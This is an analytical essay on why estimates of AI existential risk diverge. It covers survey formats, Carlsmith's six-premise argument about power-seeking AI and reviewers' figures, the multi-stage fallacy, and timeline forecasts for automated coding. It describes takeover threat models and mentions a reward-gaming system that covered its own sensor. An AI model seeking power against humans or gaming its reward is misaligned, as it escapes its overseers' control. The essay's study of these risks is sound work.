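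Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked how likely extinction or severe disempowerment would be if AI development were *unimpeded*, meaning that nobody intervened to reduce the risk. Among the 89 people who completed the surveys both before and after the event, the median answer afterward was 70%. These people had chosen to attend and had just heard the case for alarm, so their answers can't be taken as typical. But a person could answer 70% to this question and give a much lower probability of AI catastrophe overall. If they thought there was an 80% chance that governments would remove the danger completely, their overall figure would be 14%.

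Some claims overlap without either implying the other, such as Tomasik's singleton and Anthis's "unipolar AI takeoff". The rule about implied claims doesn't apply to these pairs.

### How the response format changes small probabilities

Two people can understand a question the same way and still give different probabilities because they have to answer in different formats. The most striking evidence comes from a survey of the public in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its forecasting tournament. The institute ran the survey for comparison with the tournament.

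The institute recruited 912 college graduates online and asked them to estimate, as percentages, the probability of human extinction by 2100 and of extinction caused by AI. Their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then returned to the same pool of respondents, but first showed them ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then answered by filling in X in the phrase "a 1-in-X chance".

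| Group and format | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 caused by AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Domain experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Public, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median probability of extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, and its median probability of extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The first change is 13.6 in log-odds, more than seven times the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

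The switch from percentages to "1 in X" may not explain all of this difference, because the institute introduced the list of examples at the same time. Respondents may have stayed close to the very small numbers in those examples. Those who had answered a similar question before may also have taken the new version as a hint that their first answers were too high.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute later repeated the exercise without the rarest events on the list. Several respondents then chose the lowest probability offered. He thinks they may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. The original medians fit the second explanation quite well, since 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million are both slightly lower than the probability in the president example. Many people may have had no number in mind and only thought that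 extinction was less likely than anything on the list.

Percentages have the opposite problem, because people who think something is very unlikely tend to look for a small whole number, and there are few of those above zero. Karger mentions an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as optimistic about the risk of human extinction from AI. Asked whether that meant a probability of zero, she answered, in his paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Earlier polling by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about extinction from AI by 2100 and found that the most common answer was about 1%, although the median was around 15%. That median is also far above the 2% in the institute's survey for the same outcome and date, so the public's answers can differ for reasons other than response format.

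The format of a probability also affects how readers interpret it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of research on presenting risks, recommends expected frequencies, such as 5 in every 10,000 people, for probabilities below 1%. But it warns against comparing risks in the "1 in X" form, because some people think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500, since 700 is the larger number.

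Nobody can check which of the public's two answers about extinction was more accurate, but researchers can test the same formats on rare events with known frequencies. Karger tried this informally during the interview by asking Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed her answer to 1 in 70,000 after he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. The true figure for stings is around 1 in 50,000, so the comparison brought her much closer and, unlike the list in the survey, raised her estimate. Karger expects such comparisons to improve most people's forecasts of rare events, because people get little practice in daily life at telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. In 2024 he had early results from a few hundred people suggesting that some formats do produce more accurate answers, though he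 wasn't sure they would hold up. Even if they do, researchers can't check whether those formats also make extinction forecasts more accurate.

As of that interview, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. Both groups would probably change their answers less than the public did, since superforecasters use probabilities all the time and many experts had settled views before the tournament. But even an effect thousands of times smaller could matter, because a format that lowered the experts' odds by a factor of six without changing the superforecasters' would remove nearly the whole gap between the two groups.

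The form of a question affects experts' answers too. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes asking specialists in cancer of the oesophagus to mark several probabilities on a single line from 0 to 1. The specialists seemed to space their marks to look tidy. The researchers also asked them to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics, but this was nearly impossible because the disease is so rare in the Netherlands.

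### What very small credences can tell us

Forecasters disagree greatly about small probabilities even when they all use the same format. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament data, converts each forecast into an annual risk. Across four categories of extinction risk, the 95th percentile forecast was between 66,500 and 489,000 times the 5th. These ratios exclude forecasters who answered exactly zero. For extinction from any cause, 5 of the 157 forecasters did so, all of them superforecasters.

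No evidence could change the mind of someone who really gave extinction a probability of zero, so these five presumably meant "too small to bother with". The lowest answer above zero was 0.000000001%, or 1 in 100 billion, for the whole period to 2100, which corresponds to an annual risk of about 1.3 in 10 trillion. Such a round number suggests that the forecaster kept typing zeros until the figure looked small enough. This answer and one of 0.001% are almost 14 apart in log-odds, but it is hard to believe that the two forecasters had evidence to justify a difference that large.

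The log-odds scale used in the earlier comparisons treats 0.5% and 5% as far apart, which is right only if the people who gave those numbers could distinguish between them. Tomasik's figure for an AGI design very close to CEV was 5% in 2015 and is now 0.5%, but he calls most of his numbers quick guesses and may have meant "very unlikely" both times. Similarly, if Stafforini's original figure on colonisation had been 3% instead of 1%, few readers would have noticed any difference in meaning, but his odds would have differed from Tomasik's by a factor of about 80 instead of 240.

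The experiment gives no reason to be equally suspicious of credences nearer the middle, because a person who thinks a singleton is somewhat more likely than not has a limited range of numbers to choose from in any format. But below about 1%, I would not rely on the order of magnitude unless the author shows how they got it, for example by counting past cases or multiplying several larger probabilities.

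A group's estimates of small probabilities may be more reliable for comparing risks than for judging how large each risk is. In answers given as percentages, the public's median probability of extinction caused by AI was 40% of its median for extinction from any cause. In the "1 in X" format, the ratio was 50%, even though both medians were more than half a million times lower. This evidence comes from a single pair of questions, and a ratio of medians may not match any one person's view. But it is consistent with people having some sense of how the risks compared and very little sense of how large they were.

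### Testing whether a gap is verbal

One way to test whether a gap comes from wording is to restate the claim without the disputed word and ask both people again. Each person writes down what would have to happen for their version to be true, including the deadline, any conditions, and whether they are allowing for efforts to prevent it. Both then give a probability for each version. If they agree on each version, the original gap was verbal. If they still differ, the remaining gap is the size of their real disagreement, at least on those claims. When an answer is below about 1%, it also helps to ask for it as "1 in X" and compare it with a familiar rare event. If someone's percentage and "1 in X" answers differ a hundredfold, they don't yet have a settled estimate to compare with anyone else's.

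For colonisation, this would mean asking Tomasik and Stafforini to fill in the three empty cells in the table. Tomasik's answer to the first statement would be especially useful because it would show whether he expects more suffering than happiness, the view Stafforini found so implausible.

The procedure can remove a disagreement about facts but leave people arguing about how to use a word. In 2015 Tomasik assigned a 98% probability to compatibilism, the view that free will is compatible with determinism, and Stafforini assigned it 5%. Stafforini was using "free will" in what he takes to be its ordinary sense, and he thought Tomasik had chosen a meaning because it was useful. Anthis considers the whole debate verbal. He says free will obviously exists if the phrase means a sometimes useful abstraction, and obviously doesn't if it means a freedom beyond normal physical processes. Tomasik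 and Stafforini might well accept both claims, but Stafforini would still object to Tomasik's use of the word because he says it encourages muddled thinking.

Sometimes restating a claim reveals a deeper disagreement. Tomasik and Stafforini also gave very different probabilities, 65% and 5%, that human-controlled AGI would result in less suffering than uncontrolled AGI. Replacing "suffering" with a description of what the machines would be doing would not resolve this difference, because the two disagree about which machines could suffer.

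## Gaps in the intermediate estimates behind a total

Stafforini doubts that the galaxy would be colonised because he thinks extinction would quite likely come first. His reason suggests a calculation in steps, in which humanity or its successors would have to survive long enough, become able to spread across the galaxy, and choose to do it. He and Tomasik list only their total probabilities, not one for each step, so readers can't see which step produced the gap between their answers.

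Some researchers do publish their steps. They rely on the rule that the probability of several things all happening is a product in which each factor assumes the earlier ones:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule holds whether or not the events are connected, as long as each factor really does take the earlier events for granted. Suppose Ruth and Omar both fill in the same steps. The ratio of their totals is then the product of the ratios at each step, and logarithms turn that product into a sum:

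ln(Ruth's total / Omar's total) = sum over all steps of ln(Ruth's figure / Omar's figure)

A term is positive where Ruth gives the higher probability and negative where Omar does, so large disagreements can cancel out. The terms use logarithms of probabilities rather than log-odds, which matters when a total is large. For example, 77% and 5% differ by a factor of 15 in probability and 64 in odds.

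### Carlsmith's six premises

The best public example is Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks one route to existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The short names for the premises are the ones usually used to report his reviewers' answers.

1. *Timelines* (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people.
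2. *Incentives* (80%): there are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. *Alignment difficulty* (40%): it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. *High-impact failures* (65%): some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause something like a trillion dollars of damage.
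5. *Disempowerment* (40%): this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. *Catastrophe* (95%): that loss is an existential catastrophe.

The product of Carlsmith's estimates is 5.1%, which he rounds to 5% and calls highly unstable. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to over 10%, but he didn't give new intermediate estimates. He had already told one reviewer that he was thinking of revising his 40% figure for disempowerment. He would have had to raise that figure to about 78% for the total to reach 10% through that change alone.

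Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that employed Carlsmith, asked researchers to review his draft. The table lists Carlsmith's original figures and the answers the ten named reviewers gave between 2021 and 2023. The "product" column shows the result of multiplying each person's answers together.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
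| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
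| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |

Nine of the eleven stated totals are within a percentage point of the product of the person's intermediate estimates, so those people probably just multiplied. Kokotajlo and Soares gave totals well above their products. Both suspected that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a total that is too low.

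Comparing answers premise by premise does not always explain the whole gap between two totals. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave identical answers on incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, but their stated totals differ by 0.77 on the log scale. Their answers on the other three premises account for 0.37 of that. The remaining 0.40 is the difference between Kokotajlo's stated total and the product of his answers on the six premises.

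### Similar totals for different reasons

Carlsmith's 5% is close to the philosopher Christian Tarsney's 3.5%. The next table splits the gap by premise. A positive term means Carlsmith's figure is higher, and each running total is the product of all the answers up to that point.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Tarsney | Log of the ratio | Carlsmith's running total | Tarsney's running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
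| Timelines | 65% | 55% | 0.167 | 65% | 55% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 0 | 52% | 44% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | −0.223 | 20.8% | 22% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 40% | 0.486 | 13.5% | 8.8% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | −0.223 | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 0.172 | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Sum | | | 0.378 | | |

Tarsney's and Carlsmith's totals differ by a factor of 1.46 (a log gap of 0.378). They disagree on five premises, and if all five disagreements had pointed the same way, the totals would have differed by a factor of 3.6. Tarsney expects alignment to be harder than Carlsmith does, but he is more optimistic about avoiding trillion-dollar failures. If such a failure did happen, he thinks it would be more likely to end in permanent disempowerment than Carlsmith does.

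These differences would matter if the early premises came true. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage in the way the fourth premise describes, and neither man had changed his other answers, Carlsmith's probability of catastrophe would be 38% and Tarsney's 40%.

Two reviewers who both gave a total of 2% differed even more sharply in their intermediate estimates. The philosopher David Wallace put 10% on timelines and 95% on high-impact failures if the earlier premises held. An anonymous software engineer on an AI research team put 90% on timelines and 10% on high-impact failures. If the systems Carlsmith describes were built tomorrow, Wallace's answers would imply a risk of about 17% and the engineer's about 2.5%, a difference that readers could not predict from the totals alone.

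### Two large gaps

Thorstad's total is about 233,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, although he gives the timelines premise a slightly higher probability. Their estimates differ by a factor of 400 on alignment difficulty and 80 on disempowerment, which together account for 84% of the gap on a log scale. Much of the gap therefore depends on whether Thorstad meant his estimates of 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment literally. If he had answered 1% to both, which many readers would take as much the same opinion, his total would have been 20 times higher.

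Thorstad does, however, argue for his doubts about alignment difficulty. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) criticizes the usual reasoning for that premise and for the one about high-impact failures. The reasoning starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad replies that money would help him with many of his goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Carlsmith's argument requires agents that want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment.

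Supporters of the argument point out that AI systems often learn the wrong goal. One system, rewarded when it could see few unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but thinks the known examples are far too mild to support the argument, and that many involve very simple systems. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also argues that theorems meant to prove that most agents would seek power establish too weak a claim.

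GPT-4o's refusal is weak evidence, since a model that answers correctly in conversation might still act differently when pursuing a goal on its own. Thorstad's conclusion is also more modest than his earlier probability. He argues that the leading arguments fail to establish the claim, and someone could agree with that and still give the claim a 10% probability. To get to 0.1%, a person must also think the claim was very improbable before anyone argued for it.

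By contrast, the gap between Carlsmith and Soares, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is spread across all six premises. Soares gives a higher probability for every premise, but never by more than a factor of 2.4. Multiplied together, the six estimates give 5.1% for Carlsmith and 69% for Soares, a difference of a factor of 13. In his replies to Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith says that he gives more weight to optimistic possibilities on many separate points, such as how easy alignment is and how competently society responds, and that "this adds up".

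### The objection to multiplying many steps

Soares thinks the format may largely explain Carlsmith's 5%. People like to seem reasonably uncertain, so they avoid extreme answers. If they put about 50% on each step, the total is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares calls the mistake the *multi-stage fallacy* and cites the statistician Nate Silver, who used a chain of stages to estimate Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination.

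Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps gives an exact total, provided that each probability assumes all the earlier steps have happened. Errors arise when the later estimates don't make this assumption. For example, AI alignment might be either hard or easy, with equal probability. If it is hard, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered alone, every step has a probability of 50%. But a world in which the first step has happened is probably a hard one, so the probability of the second step, given the first, is 82%. The third is 89%, and the rest are about 90%. The correct total is 27%, but using 50% for every step gives 1.6%, which is 17 times too low. In this example, a careful forecaster should give probabilities for the later steps that look overconfident.

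Soares thinks Carlsmith neglects such a dependence between high-impact failures and disempowerment. In his view, an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage is probably close to being able to kill everyone, so few failures would stop at the lower level. He also expects society to waste any warning it gets. He predicted that governments wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after the coronavirus pandemic cost about ten trillion dollars. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reactions to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thinks that if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, research bans and intense international cooperation might follow. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough to prompt that response, but thought a failure that large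 and no larger was very unlikely.

Soares tested himself and found some sign of the fallacy. He had reached 77% with a three-step version of the argument, using 85%, 95% and 95%. He then quickly filled in all six steps and got 69%, although he thought the true figure was above 77%. The drop is modest, and the fallacy may have affected him less than other people because he was willing to use numbers close to 100%.

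Carlsmith had tried to guard against framing effects in an appendix that restates the argument in three steps and in a positive form, with premises about how things go well. Soares liked the shorter version but thought the positive one missed the point. In it, humanity survives if any of the dangerous steps fails to happen, so answering 50% for each step puts the probability of survival at 7 in 8 with three steps, or 63 in 64 with six. He suggested asking instead what survival would require. Suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at only 22.5%, so moderate answers would imply a 77.5% risk.

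Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly require all three, because people might solve an easy problem in less time or with less competent researchers. He argued that some claims do depend on many things going a certain way, and that nobody should object, for example, to multiplying the probability of winning the lottery by the probability of a shark attack. The challenge is to choose steps that match the real structure of the subject. If one underlying factor connects several steps, he would make it a premise of its own. He agreed that he needed to think more about such factors and mentioned very rapid AI progress and general incompetence in society's response as candidates.

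The two men also disagree about what the six premises leave out. An AI system might cause a catastrophe even if there were no strong incentive to build it, or if alignment were easy and somebody made a mistake. Because the product excludes these routes, it underestimates the total risk from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith accepts that the routes exist but doubts that they account for more than half of the total risk, so he doubts that including them would more than double the estimate.

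Lifland objected to the argument's starting point. Carlsmith asks how humanity might fall into catastrophe, whereas Lifland would ask how it could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He compares this to how good board game players plan for positions from which they can expect to win. He worries that readers of Carlsmith's premises will picture one or a few AI systems and ask whether those would get out of control. Safety requires every developer, including those who start years later, to avoid deploying a dangerous system. If 20 projects each had an independent 97% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them would avoid it would be only 54%.

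Carlsmith thought Lifland's question was too broad for his report, since reaching a good future also depends on how people use AI systems that work as intended and on dangers unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters whether humanity can reach a point where nobody deploys systems that would disempower it, and that he could have emphasized this more. Lifland kept the six premises for his own estimate of 30%, and estimated a 35–40% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by any route.

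### How superforecasters answered

In a later project that Open Philanthropy funded, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters. They answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform and updated their forecasts. Their final medians date from May 2023.

| Premise | Superforecasters' median | Carlsmith's 2021 figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 80% | 65% |
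| Incentives | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| Stated total | 1% | 5% |

The first three premises include the claims that powerful AI is coming and that aligning it will be hard. The product of the superforecasters' medians on these premises is 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their much lower overall risk comes from the last three premises, where their product is 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought that failures would rarely be very large, that people would nearly always contain them, and that even permanent disempowerment might not be a catastrophe. Carlsmith considers that last question mainly philosophical and ethical, so he had less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% on that premise with his 95% would multiply their product by 2.4.

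The product of all six medians is 0.2%, a fifth of the total the forecasters gave directly. This resembles the multi-stage fallacy, which Good Judgment asked about in its survey, but multiplying medians can produce the same effect even if no one makes a mistake. Suppose three forecasters each estimate the probabilities of two steps. The first gives 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%. But the median estimate for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%.

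The superforecasters also gave a 6% probability to existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. That question allows 130 more years and doesn't require Carlsmith's six steps, so the 6% is compatible with the 1%. Carlsmith wrote in 2023 that the exercise had lowered his confidence somewhat, but their written arguments mostly didn't persuade him, so he hadn't moved far towards their figures.

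### Kokotajlo and Lifland on automated coding

Kokotajlo and Lifland now forecast AI progress together, using one computer model and mostly the same evidence, but their forecasts differ. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives mid-2028 as Kokotajlo's median date for an *automated coder* and mid-2030 as Lifland's. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

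Three months earlier, their medians had been late 2029 and early 2032. Both men then moved their medians about a year and a half earlier because of faster progress on coding tasks, but most of the gap remained.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model, which forecasts AI progress from numerical inputs. The April forecasts of when an automated coder will exist relied heavily on the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Each forecaster estimates how fast the horizon is doubling and what length it must reach for an automated coder to exist.

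When a reader asked what explained the gap, Lifland replaced Kokotajlo's inputs with his own, one at a time. The dates below, except his overall median, come from his answer, which the AI Futures Project published.

| Inputs | Median date for an automated coder |
| --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's | June 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's, but the horizon doubles every 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 |
| The same, and the required horizon is 125 years instead of 1 | December 2029 |
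| Lifland's | November 2029 |
| Lifland's overall view, after adjusting for what the model leaves out | mid-2030 |

Different estimates of the doubling time account for four months of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts, and different estimates of the required horizon account for 14. The remaining inputs narrow the gap by one month. Judgments outside the model add another seven months or so. Lifland calls the biggest of these a difference of "vibes", since Kokotajlo finds it natural that present progress leads to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

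The required horizons of one year and 125 years are only seven doublings apart. At a steady 4.5 months each, these would take 31 months, but the model lets the doublings speed up, so they take only 14. Because of this speedup, each input's share of the gap depends partly on the order in which Lifland changed the inputs, whereas order makes no difference in a product of probabilities like Carlsmith's.

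Lifland gives two reasons for the difference in required horizons. Kokotajlo thinks that an automated coder could manage with a lower success rate and that the tasks it must do are shorter. The second disagreement is partly about how to count time when many people work on one task in parallel, so some of the 14 months may come from a difference in measurement rather than in what the two men expect AI to do.

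The inputs Lifland and Kokotajlo agree on also affect how close their medians are. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI Futures model has 33 inputs, and changing only the one that controls how much the doublings speed up could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Lifland doesn't list this input among his important differences with Kokotajlo. If they had disagreed strongly about it, their medians could have been decades apart.

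In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stopped relying on the time horizon alone, partly because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Different estimates of that required horizon had caused most of the April gap. The project now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and it also uses those companies' revenue. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already doubles programmers' speed, that the gain beyond normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. On a simple projection, reaching that speed-up would take about 21 months.

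All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But the forecasters knew their earlier dates when they chose the new inputs. Although they tried not to look at the results while choosing, they admit they may still have favoured numbers that confirmed what they already believed. If so, the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears.

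The August update also showed that the forecasters had not agreed on what they were predicting. Their documentation implied that the dates allowed for delays such as government restrictions, but some of them had assumed that nothing would slow the technology down. They now all make that assumption. Part of the April gap that Lifland attributed to intuition may have arisen because the forecasters were answering different questions.

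## Different starting points for unprecedented events

Splitting a forecast into steps shows where two people differ, but each step still needs a probability, and an unprecedented event has no past frequency on which to base one. Tomasik gave 50% to Earth-originating intelligence colonising the whole galaxy and Stafforini gave 10%, so their odds differ by a factor of nine. Nothing in their comments suggests that either man had evidence the other lacked. The available evidence is one planet, one technological species and an apparently empty sky. It is compatible with either outcome, so people who start with very different probabilities tend to remain far apart.

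### Whether the risk of extinction will fall

Stafforini supports his 10% only with his estimate of a 20% extinction risk this century and the remark that "we have a long way to go". His argument depends less on the 20% than on how the risk changes after this century.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century. If it stays at 20% in every later century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%, and over longer periods it falls towards zero. If the risk instead halves each century, to 10% in the next, 5% in the one after, and so on, the chance of surviving for ever is about 65%.

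If these were the only possibilities, and extinction were the only obstacle to colonisation, a person's probability for colonisation would be roughly 0.65 times their credence in the falling pattern. They would need a credence of 77% to reach Tomasik's 50%, and 15% to reach Stafforini's 10%. Different guesses about a trend that nobody has observed could therefore explain the whole gap between the two estimates.

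Waiting for more evidence would reduce the disagreement very slowly. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century under both patterns, so surviving it would not be evidence for either. After ten centuries without extinction, the likelihood ratio in favour of the falling pattern would be about six. That would raise the second person's credence in it from 15% to 52%, still slightly below the first person's starting credence.

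Carl Sagan thought many planets might go through a dangerous stage, in which a species can destroy itself but has not yet learned to limit that power. The *time of perils* hypothesis, named after a phrase of his, holds that humanity is in this stage now and that the risk will drop to a low level if we get through it. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who think both that the present risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value are relying on this hypothesis.

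His simplest model shows why. Let v be the value of a century of human existence and r the risk of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk per century, r, is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, and if r is 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, where v is the value of one century, so the gain is f × v regardless of r. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century, whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. Later centuries might be more valuable than this one, but even if value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth less than five present centuries when the risk stays at 20%.

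The answer changes if the danger is temporary. The table applies Thorstad's formula to a perilous period with a 20% risk per century, followed by a safer period.

| Length of the perilous period | Chance of surviving it | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if later risk is 1% a century | The same, if later risk is 0.01% a century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 centuries | 160 centuries |
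| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 centuries | 27 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

The value can be astronomical only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting this are weak. For example, settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at about 1 in 10,000 a century, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks. Most of Ord's total comes from AI and engineered pandemics, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a machine able to take over the Earth. More distant settlements might be safer, but humanity would have to survive long enough to build them.

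Another reason comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model. In it, people gain less from extra consumption as they grow richer and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls towards zero. This is at least a mechanism, and economists have proposed a similar one for pollution. But the model ties risk to how much a society consumes. If the danger comes from what new technology lets a few people do, a richer society could spend heavily on safety and still face more danger.

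One reply is that a superintelligent AI that did not destroy humanity might keep the risk low permanently, a possibility Thorstad sets aside when he considers settlement and economic growth. A singleton might do the same, but that can't explain much of the gap on colonisation, since Tomasik and Stafforini gave a singleton almost the same probability. Distance may eventually provide safety too. Lukas Finnveden, who has modelled how civilisations spread through the universe, thinks a species that had begun to settle other galaxies would be very unlikely to go extinct all at once.

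A person also doesn't need to be confident that the risk will fall. Someone who gives the most favourable case in the table a 10% probability and the least favourable 90% should value the same cut in risk at about 16 centuries. Thorstad could answer that 10% is too high, but then the dispute is about how improbable the hypothesis was before anyone argued for it.

Ord's figures imply that he expects the risk to fall. He gives humanity a 1 in 6 risk of existential catastrophe by 2120 and at least an even chance of never suffering one. For both to hold, the total risk over all later centuries can be at most 40% if humanity reaches 2120 without a catastrophe. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 a century, the total would pass 40% in less than three centuries.

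### Which past cases to count

Forecasters often start from a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. To estimate the probability that the galaxy will be colonised, one forecaster could start from species on Earth, most of which have gone extinct and none of which has settled another planet. Another could start from human migration, which took people to nearly every habitable part of the Earth. The forecaster who uses the first class will start with a much lower probability.

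In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for another unprecedented event, human extinction caused by superhuman AI by 2070. The starting probability ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he chose and combined the classes. Previously known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and supernovae, gave an average of about 0.005% over fifty years. The effect of newly capable species on other species gave 6.7%, because many large animals died out soon after humans arrived.

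Inventions that had seemed threatening gave a starting point of about 4%, even though none of them has caused human extinction. That figure comes largely from the formula Freitas-Groff used to avoid an estimate of zero. He acknowledges the complaint that this method ends in "reference-class tennis", where each side answers the other with its favourite comparison. But he thinks it is still useful to know which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. In this case, the more a person's starting point depends on what humans did to other animals, the more worried they will be.

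### MacAskill and Ord on the most influential time

MacAskill (2019) began the most detailed public debate about a starting point of this kind by arguing, in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, that we probably aren't. He counts one time as more influential than another if someone who wanted to benefit the very long-run future would rather give extra resources, for immediate use, to a like-minded person living at the first time than to one living at the second. It seemed to him that many people who worry about extinction put the probability that our century is the most influential of all above 10%, and often above 30%.

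He first estimated how many centuries there might be. Stars will keep forming for about a trillion years, or ten billion centuries, and he gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. This gives an expected total of a million centuries, and if each is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for ours is 1 in a million. Since earlier centuries may have an advantage, he also considered counting only the first tenth of them, which gives 1 in 100,000.

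MacAskill then asked how much the evidence should change the starting probability. People in the most influential century would surely see signs that it was special, but people in other centuries, such as those who lived through the Reformation or the world wars, might well have seen similar signs. If such signs appear in 1% of ordinary centuries, the likelihood ratio is 100, which raises a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Reaching 1 in 10 would take a ratio of more than 10,000. MacAskill thought informal arguments about future technology could not be that strong, and he settled on a probability between 0.1% and 1%, an interval he called "very made-up and very unstable".

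He also thought such a conclusion should make us suspicious of our own reasoning. If a dealer turns over a pack of cards in perfect order, we should doubt that anyone shuffled it. Any other particular order is just as improbable after a fair shuffle, but it doesn't suggest another explanation. Similarly, if we seem to be living at the most important moment in history, an obvious alternative explanation is that we made a mistake.

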